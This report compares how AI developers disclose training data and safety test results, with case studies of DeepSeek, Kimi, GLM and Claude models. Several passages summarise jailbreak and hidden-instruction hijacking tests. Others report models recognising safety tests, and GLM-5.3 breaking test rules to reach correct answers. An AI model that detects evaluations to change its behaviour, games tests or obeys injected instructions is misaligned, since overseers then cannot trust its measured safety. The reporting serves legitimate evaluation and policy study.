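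Nvidia releases datasets as well as descriptions, but the full mix is spread across several reports, because one of them mainly covers additions since *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). Other developers use these datasets heavily. About 70% of Motif 3's training data came from Nvidia, as did the code dataset used for the German-English model. The training data behind Nvidia's newest models is harder to trace. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), each was trained on 1 trillion tokens to imitate a larger Nemotron 3 model, so its sources include the larger model's training data.

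Going by its scores in the Stanford index, IBM's Granite 3.3 also belongs well above DeepSeek and Qwen on the ladder.

Fully open projects publish the data itself. The best known is Olmo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The most ambitious may be *K2-Horizon* (2026), which a university in Abu Dhabi released in November. It consists of six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, and comes with 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 saved versions from different points in training, and the code. The downloadable data covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. For later stages, the developers released the programs that produced the data, which others can run to generate similar, though probably not identical, text.

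The Swiss project Apertus pays more attention to the law. Website owners can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers to stay away. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the team applied these opt-outs retroactively, so if an owner blocks AI crawlers this year, the team also removes copies of the site's pages from earlier years. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) adds that the team removes personal information and excludes datasets licensed only for research or non-commercial use. The team records its decisions in a public spreadsheet.

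*Apertus 1.5* also shows why the exact filtering rule matters. Keeping only sites whose robots.txt files the developers had on record would remove about 96% of MINT-1T, a large public collection of web pages with images. Excluding only sites known to have opted out would remove about 2%. A company could truthfully claim to respect opt-outs under either rule.

Even the fullest disclosure requires some trust, because publishing a dataset doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on it. *OPEN-1B* (2026) argues that outsiders can verify this only if every computation in training gives exactly the same result when they repeat it. Its developers describe their small model as the first that outsiders can fully audit.

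### The leading closed models

The big closed developers describe their training data in a paragraph or so. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, from May 2025, lists public web pages, non-public data from other companies, work by paid contractors, data from users who opted in, and text that Anthropic generated itself. It gives only these broad categories, without naming specific sources or giving amounts or shares. Google and OpenAI also scored poorly on data acquisition in the Stanford index, though all three companies' documents for newer models may disclose more or less.

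*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on the origins of training data, concludes that closed models come with little or no information about where their data came from. That conclusion is fair for the three leaders but too broad for Writer, which scored well above them on data acquisition.

### Three models, three questions

Olmo 3, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude 4 show what these differences mean for someone with a practical question about copyright, personal data or test contamination.

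| | Olmo 3 (fully open) | DeepSeek-V4 (open-weight) | Claude 4 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining | More than 32 trillion tokens | Not disclosed |
| Sources | Named, with shares | Broad categories | Broad types of source |
| Copyright: is my work in it? | Search the data | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Personal data: am I in it? | Search the data | Cannot tell | Cannot tell, unless I opted in as a user |
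| Contamination: are the test questions in it? | Compare the data with the test | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

Outsiders can download Olmo 3's main pretraining dataset and examine it instead of relying on Ai2's description. *SwaFlow* (2026) counted the dataset's tokens and found that 76% come from Common Crawl pages, 14% from scientific PDFs and 7% from code. Most of the rest is mathematics, and Wikipedia accounts for only 0.04%. An academic publisher could use this breakdown to decide to search the PDFs for its own articles. The search would show whether Ai2 used an article, but not whether the use was legal.

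A person can search for their name or address in the same way. Finding this information wouldn't remove it from copies of the model that people have already downloaded, but it would give the person something specific to complain about.

Full access to training data helps researchers most when they check for test contamination, the presence of test questions in that data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a method for keeping test questions out of the 100 billion tokens used in midtraining, a later stage that concentrates on skills such as maths and reasoning. Researchers can search the data for test questions to check whether the method worked. The paper also lists the sources in the midtraining mix with their sizes. For example, one set of synthetic maths problems contributed 898 million tokens, or 0.9%.

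The published data is hard to work with. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) estimates that the pretraining tokens alone would fill about 24 terabytes, far more than an author could search on a laptop. The dataset also marks repeated passages for removal in 14.3% of the web documents, but its documentation doesn't explain how to apply the marks. *SwaFlow* left the passages in, so its copy differs slightly from the text that Olmo's developers used.

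*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the model's training data in two paragraphs. It lists maths, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories", with a particular emphasis on scientific papers and technical reports. An academic publisher therefore has good reason to suspect that DeepSeek used its articles, but no way to confirm it. The report describes a filter against mass-produced web pages, but the data section doesn't mention removing personal information or test questions. It also describes the data as an addition to that of DeepSeek-V3, so readers have to consult the older report and guess how much still applies.

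People with the weights can also try *membership inference*, which means guessing whether a text was in the training data from how a model responds to it. A model often assigns unusually high probabilities to the words of a passage it has seen, and anyone running DeepSeek-V4 can compute those probabilities. But to check whether such a method works, researchers need a model whose training data they know, which is why *OLMo-Detect* (2026) built its benchmark for these methods on OLMo 2. Fully open models such as OLMo 2 therefore help people investigate other models, but the result is still a guess with an error rate, and it doesn't depend on anything DeepSeek disclosed about its training data.

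Claude 4's system card shows people little about whether Anthropic trained on their personal data. Those who never let Anthropic train on their chats can infer that it didn't use those chats, but they can't learn from the card whether the training data included a web page about them. Outsiders also usually can't get the model probabilities they would need to check this with membership inference.

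Readers can't answer any of the three questions from a token count, and broad categories give them only hints. If the developer names its sources, a newspaper or large website can tell whether its content was used, but a person mentioned on one page of that site can't tell whether the page was included. For questions about privacy and contamination, a good description of how the data was filtered is the most useful substitute for the data itself, provided that readers believe it.

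### Downloads increasingly come without data

Release documents from individual developers don't show what most people who download models receive. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) measured this on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Its full dataset covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025.

The figures on training data come from a smaller sample. The researchers took the 200 most downloaded models for each of 265 weeks, which gave them 2,875 different models that accounted for about half of all downloads. Paid annotators recorded whether each developer had disclosed its training data and whether the data was publicly available. The researchers weighted the results by downloads.

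| Share of downloads | 2022 or earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Data disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Data disclosed but unavailable | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Data not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

In 2025, for the first time, models with undisclosed training data accounted for more downloads than models with available data. Longpre and colleagues sometimes describe the top row as models with any disclosed information about their data, but a model whose data is described at length but has no download link wouldn't count.

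The average could have fallen this far even if no developer had become more secretive, because the kinds of models people download have changed. Before late 2022, about three quarters of downloads were of small models that turn text into numbers for searching and sorting. Since then, people have moved to chatbots and image generators, which are much larger and more valuable.

Copied models may also distort the figures. Some groups on Hugging Face specialise in compressing or converting other people's models, and three of them received more than 22% of recent downloads. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark of models for use in government, points out that a modified model may keep the original's abilities without its documentation. If annotators marked such copies as undisclosed, one popular model could lower the average repeatedly, once for each undocumented copy.

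Documentation is still poor when each model counts equally. Of the 39 models *MÖVE* covers, only 7 have full documentation of how the developer selected and prepared the data. About half have no information on what the developer did to keep out unsuitable material.

The figures from Longpre and colleagues show that downloadable weights have become a poor sign of downloadable training data. In 2022, most popular models on Hugging Face came with both, but by 2025 fewer than half did. The figures can't show whether closed developers disclose less, because they cover only downloadable models.

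### Which open developers disclose more

Fully open developers disclose more about training data than closed ones almost by definition. For other open-weight developers, the best evidence comes from Islam and Zaman (2026). *What Carries Forward?* applies 24 pretraining indicators from the Stanford index to 41 releases. GPT-5.6 found the evidence and proposed scores, and both authors then checked every score.

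The 27 ordinary open-weight releases averaged 5.2 points out of 24, and the 14 fully open ones averaged 16.1. The best open-weight release scored 10 and the worst fully open one scored 14, so the groups didn't overlap. Islam and Zaman warn that the comparison is partly circular, because they classed releases as fully open when developers shared the data and code, and releases earn points on some of the indicators for that same sharing.

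Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 came with the size of the dataset. Only 5 came with an adequate account of how the developer acquired the data, 2 with the mix of languages, and none with the mix of subjects. Fourteen releases earned the point for explaining the purpose of filtering, and 10 earned the point for describing the methods.

Several developers' scores have fallen with later releases. DeepSeek's first three releases scored 6 each, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. Meta scored 10 for its first Llama model, for which it named the data sources and gave the share of each. It scored 6 for Llama 2 and 8 for Llama 3.1, which had a better account of filtering but no equivalent list of sources. Meta released the weights of all three models, so releasing weights did not prevent it from disclosing less about data than it had for the first.

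The scoring criteria are so strict that no release, not even Olmo 3, earned the point for giving outsiders access to the data, although the *SwaFlow* researchers had no trouble getting it. The sample leaves out Nvidia, IBM, Moonshot and Z.ai, and Nvidia might have scored in the gap between the two groups. Islam and Zaman didn't score any closed models, so the comparison with closed developers still depends on the Stanford index.

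The evidence only partly supports the claim that open-weight developers disclose more about training data. Ordinary open-weight developers usually disclose the size of their training data, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not, and many publish useful accounts of how they filter it. They have no clear lead over closed developers in disclosing where the data came from. Fully open projects, Nvidia, and enterprise developers such as IBM disclose much more than closed developers do.

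### Why developers keep data secret

Copyright is the most obvious reason developers withhold information about training data. A company that says it used a collection of pirated books gives plaintiffs evidence, and one that publishes the books may be infringing again. Companies can sometimes also keep training data undisclosed during litigation. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) notes that in the litigation against OpenAI, the court ordered disclosure of logs of the models' outputs, not of the training data.

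Legal risk is a good reason not to publish the text, and an understandable though less admirable reason not to name the sources. It doesn't explain why so few developers disclose the mix of languages or subjects, which would help few plaintiffs. Apertus shows that a developer can reduce the risk by leaving material out, but that means giving up data. Fully open projects aren't immune from copyright claims either. *K2-Horizon* puts open licences on its datasets, but a licence on a collection can't grant rights that belong to the people who wrote the web pages in it.

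The commercial reason for withholding training data is at least as strong. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes essentially all the gains from the later stages of training to better data and practice environments, and describes its training algorithms as standard. It also explains the model's architecture in enough detail for a rival to copy much of it. A company that believes its advantage lies in its data has good reason to keep that data private and loses little by disclosing the rest.

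Developers can publish their training data and still build a good model. The largest K2-Horizon model ranked first or second on most coding and agent benchmarks against four open-weight models from around the same time, including GLM-5.2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. It is still some way behind the leading models. On Toolathlon-Verified, which tests how well models use software tools, its developers report a score of 65.3, while Moonshot reports 76.5 for Kimi K3. The organisations that release data also have less to lose by doing so. Universities don't depend on selling access to a model, and Nvidia sells the chips that other companies need to train on its datasets. Their example may therefore not persuade a company whose main product is its model.

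Some people also raise security concerns. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) points out that published data and training code make it easier for a country to train its own model. This could be a danger or a benefit, depending on the country. Apertus's supporters in the Swiss government would presumably call it a benefit.

A less flattering reason for withholding details is that the data may include the outputs of other companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, so a developer that did so would be unwise to document it. DeepSeek says it removes text generated by "less capable models", which leaves open what it does with text from more capable ones. This doesn't show that DeepSeek broke anyone's terms, and chatbot text is now so common on the web that any large crawl will pick some up.

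Nvidia could name the Qwen models that generated its synthetic data because Alibaba releases them for others to use. Developers risk little by disclosing a model they had permission to use, but have the most reason to stay silent when they lacked permission. Businesses that build on a model are therefore least likely to learn about its training data when that data has a legal problem.

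## What developers publish about safety tests

Leading Chinese developers, most of which release weights, seldom publish safety results for their models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish much more, including results from tests for dangerous capabilities. However, outsiders with enough computing power can repeat many of the tests that open-weight developers report, but few of those three companies' tests.

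### Thirty-one releases out of 857

The figures on Chinese developers come from *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier* (2026), by the Californian technology research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm reviewed 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis counted a release as having a safety result only if it could match a published result to that specific model. A company-wide promise to build safe AI would not count.

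| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| A safety result from the developer | 31 | 3.6% |
| A claim about safety testing, without figures | 10 | 1.2% |
| A mention only in press or investor accounts | 3 | 0.4% |
| Nothing | 813 | 94.9% |

Only nine releases, or 1.1%, had safety test results at or before launch. The other 22 results came later. This delay is a serious drawback for an open-weight model because people may already have downloaded it. DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025 with a paper that had no section on safety tests. It published detailed safety results in September, when a revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature*.

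The 3.6% figure probably makes these companies look more secretive than they are, because SemiAnalysis counted every variant of a model as a separate release. Alibaba, for example, launched Qwen3 in eight sizes. If a developer tests only the largest size and publishes the result, the other seven count as having no published results. Suppose all 857 releases came in families of eight, and each of the 31 results belonged to a different family. Even under these assumptions, which favor the developers, only about 29% of families would have a published result.

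The period also begins in 2021, when few developers tested language models for dangerous capabilities, so the total for the whole period could be low even if developers improved in the last year or two.

SemiAnalysis made no matching count of American companies, which is a bigger problem for comparing open-weight and closed developers. OpenAI and Google have also released many small and specialised models since 2021, so they would probably score well below 100% under the same rule, though I expect their scores would be much higher than 3.6%.

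It also does not measure how much testing took place. China Economic Review notes that the companies behind the 813 silent releases could have run tests privately.

### Are the nine companies open-weight developers?

SemiAnalysis chose the companies by nationality, so the count mixes different release strategies. Its breakdown separates five start-ups from four large technology firms:

| Group | Companies | Releases | With a safety result | Share |
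|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start-ups | DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Z.ai | 317 | 20 | 6.3% |
| Large firms | Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent | 540 | 11 | 2.0% |

All five start-ups have released the weights of leading models. Among the large firms, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent have released both open-weight and closed models. ByteDance has kept its main Doubao models closed but released the weights of some others.

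The start-ups published about three times as many safety test results per release as the large firms, which is the opposite of the expected pattern if releasing weights made companies disclose less about safety. However, the large firms averaged 135 releases each and the start-ups 63, so the large firms' rate may be lower simply because they release more variants. The difference per company is small, with the start-ups publishing four results each on average and the large firms about three.

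The count is therefore good evidence that leading Chinese developers publish few safety results, but weak evidence that open weights are the reason, because the Chinese companies that keep more of their models closed don't seem to publish more of them.

### Seven models on one checklist

Release documents allow a more direct comparison between open-weight and closed models. The table below covers six models from 2025 and one from August 2026. The 2025 models are from roughly the same generation as those in the latest Stanford index. Their developers may disclose more or less about newer models.

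| Model | Dangerous-capability results | Main methods | Outside testers | Safety results at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | Biology, cyber, autonomy | Human trials, expert review, automated tasks | Named | Yes |
| GPT-5 (closed) | Biology and chemistry, cyber, AI self-improvement | Expert questions, automated tasks | Named | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | Biology and other weapons, cyber, AI research, deception | Expert questions, automated tasks | Unnamed | No, weeks later |
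| DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) | None | Refusal and bias tests | None | No, eight months later |
| Kimi K2 (open-weight) | None | Refusal tests | None | No, later the same month |
| Qwen3 (open-weight) | None | None | None | None |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | Cyber | Public benchmarks, searches for flaws in real software | Named partners | Yes, before the weights |

The 2025 rows are consistent with the Stanford index, in which the leading closed developers scored far higher on risks than the large open-weight ones. They also show that the tests differed in kind as well as number. DeepSeek and Moonshot mostly tested whether their models were willing to help with something harmful, while the closed developers also tested whether their models were able to.

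Moonshot tested Kimi K2 with Promptfoo, an open-source tool that generates hostile requests, on subjects such as weapons, cybercrime and privacy. Some requests were direct, while others used tricks such as encoding the request or making several attempts to overcome the model's safeguards. Moonshot reported how often Kimi K2 and three other open-weight models responded safely.

These refusal test results help a company that wants to run Kimi K2 unmodified, but they are much less useful for judging what an attacker could do after retraining the model to stop refusing, because they don't measure what the model knows or can do. To account for this, OpenAI retrained its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be more dangerous and tested the result before release.

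The closed developers also compare their results with thresholds, the levels of capability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 gives an unusually clear example, a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another could also use Claude Opus 4 without its usual safeguards. The first group's plans scored 25% on average, and the second group's scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high.

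Anthropic had estimated that a factor of 5 would mean significant additional risk and that a factor of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. The result was just under 2.8. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stronger protections, so it added them as a precaution. It published enough information for readers to argue that 2.8 is too high or that the trial was too artificial.

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card leaves more to the company's judgement. The company treated the model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra safeguards, although it said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The card gives scores on several biology tests, but no single score determines the rating.

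CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This is some evidence that OpenAI's safety standards can stop a release, but the announcement is much less informative without numbers. To judge whether the bar is in the right place, people outside the company would need to know what it is and how far the model fell short.

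### Can a reader check the results?

Outsiders usually can't repeat the safety tests that developers run on closed models. To repeat Anthropic's weapons trial, for example, they would need the full task and the grading scheme, neither of which Anthropic has published, and a version of Claude without safeguards, which customers can't get. For nuclear weapons, Anthropic relies on tests by a US government agency and doesn't publish the results.

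Some of this secrecy is justified because full details could help an attacker, but it means readers must trust the company on the results that matter most.

Outside testing partly solves the problem. The research group METR published its own account of its work on GPT-5, so readers didn't have to rely on OpenAI's summary. But outside testers still need the company's permission and, often, special access. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, that some providers give such access to defensive security researchers, but that academics who study offensive capabilities find it much harder to get.

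Open-weight developers publish fewer safety test results, but theirs are easier to check. Anyone can download Kimi K2 and use Promptfoo to run the same kinds of attack on it. The tool will generate different requests, so the figures won't match exactly, but a large discrepancy would be obvious.

Moonshot's test is repeatable, but it used only three requests for each combination of subject and trick. A model that complies with such requests 63% of the time would still refuse all three about 5% of the time, so three refusals don't establish that a model is very safe. Moonshot's overall averages are more reliable because they combine many such results, but they give little information about any one kind of attack.

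Developers already know how to report a test so that others can repeat it. The model card for Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* gives the settings used for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. They include how randomly the model chose its words, how long its answers could be (163,840 tokens) and how much text it could work with at once (300,000 tokens). The card also advises leaving the model's reasoning effort at its maximum to reproduce benchmark scores. Safety results need at least this much detail, because a model given more time or better tools may do more harm.

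They also need a description of the system around the model. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on that whole system, including what an AI agent has permission to do. A closed developer can test the system it sells with its filters switched on, but an open-weight developer can't test its downloaders' systems because each downloader builds a different one. It can still report what the model does with no filters and a good set of tools, which is the setup an attacker would try to create.

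*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same attacks never succeeded against Anthropic's Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, so readers have reason to want independent confirmation.

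Researchers can test GLM-5.3 by downloading it and trying the techniques. Repeating the test on Claude is riskier. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, notes that Anthropic screens requests for signs of hacking and can shut down accounts, so a researcher who tried hard to reproduce the result might lose access before finishing. Anthropic can also change its filters at any time, so a later test might not be of the same system.

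### GLM-5.3: scores first, weights later

GLM-5.3 is the only open-weight model in the table with dangerous-capability results. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

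Z.ai also published security test figures for GLM-5.3. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, another security test, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's score. Z.ai and its partners, which included two universities and several Chinese security firms, also used the model to find 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects. They rated more than 1,000 of these as medium or high risk.

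Z.ai disclosed this dangerous capability before anyone could download the model. But it also had a commercial incentive to publish the numbers, even if it had no interest in safety, because a security company reading that GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 would see a reason to use it. Whether a developer publishes results that make its product look bad, such as how often an attacker can get around the safeguards, is a better test of its candour.

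Readers can check Z.ai's CyberGym score more easily than Anthropic's. The benchmark and GLM-5.3's weights are public, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. However, Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which the model violated instructions. If GLM-5.3 can reach right answers by breaking a test's rules, its CyberGym score may overstate its skill.

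Z.ai said it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so someone who runs the model on their own computer doesn't have to install the screening or monitoring. A release document for an open-weight model should therefore report how well the model resists misuse without them, because a single result for the whole protected system would be misleading.

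The two-week delay has a similar limitation. It gave Z.ai and its partners time to find problems and some software makers time to fix flaws. But the scores came out at the start of that period, so they couldn't show what the extra testing found or whether any result would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private.

### Do weaker models need less testing?

The best defence of open-weight developers' silence about safety tests is that their models are weaker than closed ones. If a more capable closed model has been on sale for months without causing a disaster, a weaker model seems unlikely to cause one. Expensive tests would then only confirm what everyone could already infer, and a start-up could reasonably spend the money elsewhere.

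The premise that closed models are more capable is broadly true. *Media Monitor* reports that in October 2026 the top eight models on a leading general ranking were all closed. The gap may also grow. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) describes pressure on Chinese labs, which could fall up to nine months behind, from export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

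A lag of that length only delays the danger. Claude Opus 4 was capable enough in May 2025 that Anthropic released it only with added protections against biological weapons. Various tests have found lags of three to ten months, so the best open-weight models had probably matched its general abilities by the spring of 2026. Their developers couldn't cite Claude's release as proof that such a model was safe to release, because Claude's release depended on safeguards, most of which users can remove when they can download the weights.

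Cyber capabilities followed the same course more quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Fasano and colleagues explain that this gave selected defenders a head start, which they used to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About four months later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues judge that it also has strong cyber abilities, and they cite the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

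GLM-5.3 was "weaker" only in the sense that better models existed. A model is dangerous once it is capable enough to help someone cause serious harm, even if a rival has since released a stronger one, so comparing it with other models is the wrong way to decide whether to test it.

General rankings can also hide a model's strengths. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 came second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects. KrASIA adds that this doesn't mean GLM-5.3 nearly matches Fable 5 at everything. A developer that looked only at its model's overall ranking could conclude that the model was months behind and miss the one subject in which it had almost caught up. CAISI's assessment of the earlier GLM-5.2 avoids this problem by giving separate results for subjects such as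 mathematics and software engineering alongside a combined score.

Others argue that testing and restricting open models achieves little because attackers will get equivalent ones elsewhere. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that limiting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people from obtaining similar capabilities once other models are freely available. He may be right about restrictions, but his argument is not a reason for developers to keep test results private. If a capability will spread anyway, hospitals and software firms have even more need to know when it arrives and how strong it is.

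The argument that less capable models need less safety testing is stronger for small models. Many of the 857 releases that SemiAnalysis counted must be compact versions, older models or tools for narrow tasks, and running a bioweapons trial on each of them would be of little use. A developer could test the strongest model in a family and explain the lack of further results with a short statement that the others scored lower on the relevant skills.

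Cost is also a better excuse for skipping some tests than others. A trial like Anthropic's requires recruiting people and having experts grade their plans. An automated benchmark such as CyberGym is much cheaper for a company that has just trained a large model, and developers already run dozens of benchmarks to show how well their models write code. Cost is an especially poor excuse for Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent, which are far richer than the start-ups but published safety results for a smaller share of their releases.

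## What outside testers find in open-weight models

Outsiders can test an open-weight model even if its developer has published no safety results, so the missing reports might matter less than they seem to. Government institutes, security firms and small laboratories have tested the leading Chinese models, and some of their findings are more useful than anything the developers published. But these testers have concentrated on a few well-known models and mostly on hacking, and they usually report after people have downloaded the weights.

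### The case for leaving it to outsiders

Everyone who downloads a model gets the same fixed copy, so a tester's results apply to the copy that a hospital or software firm runs. Testers don't need permission, so the developer can't choose friendly ones or hold back an embarrassing result. An independent report is also more believable than a company's account of its own product. On this argument, a start-up that releases its weights without a safety report helps the public more than if it had published only the report.

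Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that outsiders can check whether an open-weight model behaves as its developer claims, and can attack it with the same tools real attackers would use. Staff at Z.ai, a company that benefits if people accept this argument, co-wrote the framework with the consultancy Concordia AI. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, agree that open weights allow more testing, but they also want developers to be open about their methods and evaluations.

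Not everyone has the hardware to test the largest open-weight models. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, roughly ten times the memory of an Nvidia H200 chip. But testers can rent the hardware, and the tests can be cheap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long simulated attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

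### Results the developers had not published

Z.ai reported no results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, its safeguards or its resistance to hijacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers all three. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and checked this set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's benchmark scores.

The hijacking test simulated an assistant with access to someone's email, calendar and documents, in which the testers had hidden malicious instructions. None of the publicly known attacks they tried worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 withstood them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

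GLM-5.2 did worse on safeguards. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten longer tasks that required it to build an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. The hijacking results would reassure a company choosing a model for an office assistant, but a security agency would worry more about the exploits. Together, these results are close to what a safety report from Z.ai would have covered, but Z.ai didn't write one and might have been reluctant to publish the safeguard results.

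Outsiders can also check developers' claims. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading American models, but CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks and estimated the gap at about eight months. CAISI had committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't choose them based on their results. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on a public software test, SWE-Bench Verified, and by 34 on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private.

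GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, scored 73% and 41% on the same two tests, close to V4 Pro's 74% and 44%. The gap between V4 Pro's scores therefore doesn't necessarily mean that DeepSeek trained it to do well on public tests. The private test may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones.

Outside testers sometimes report on subjects that a Chinese developer has good reason to avoid. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from 2025, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A foreign company that tried the model only in English would probably have missed the censorship.

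GLM-5.3 has been tested by the most outside groups. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of the security firm Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model. The rule-breaking that Pogorelec describes happened in separate evaluations, so it doesn't by itself cast doubt on the three successes.

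Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The model's developer, Z.ai, had reported an improvement of about that size, so the outside test supported its claim.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Models that can tell a test from real use may mislead outside testers as well as developers. Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, measured how often Chinese models recognise a test. Its two founders used a test from Anthropic that puts a model in a fictional situation that threatens its goals or continued operation (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*).

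Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for recognising safety tests. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republished the story, gives 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers linked DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning rather than better behaviour. Chinese models had scored near zero a few months earlier. The closed model Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80%.

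Constantin writes that the Chinese models also adjust their behaviour when they detect a test. The percentages measure only recognition, so they don't show how often this happens. Chow is more cautious, writing that awareness could allow models to game safety tests.

In *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, the biology software company LatchBio reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3 referred to the evaluation set-up in about 61% of 2,544 runs, against 28% for the closed model Claude Sonnet 5. This test and the previous one used different models and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but they do show that generalising from either is risky. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and found no single safety protocol that testers apply consistently across leading models. Testers differ in how many attempts they make, what they assume about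 the attacker and which judges they use.

Testers can read all of an open-weight model's written reasoning, whereas providers of closed models often show customers only a summary.

### Fifteen models without names

Chinese institutions test Chinese models too. The most active may be the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. In July 2025 it tested 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeff Ding. CAICT rated one model's risk "controllable", three low, nine medium and two high.

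CAICT left most of the reported results anonymous. A company using one of the 15 models knows that two were rated high-risk, but not whether it is using one of those two. Another laboratory could download and test the models, but it would need CAICT's questions and grading rules to reproduce the ratings. CAICT also reported that attacks caused a "200% surge" in how often one Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content, but did not name that model either.

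CAICT has named DeepSeek's R1 in one case, when it and the financial technology company Ant Group found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. Researchers at Peking University found that certain inputs could make R1 reason without stopping, which could be expensive for anyone running it as a service.

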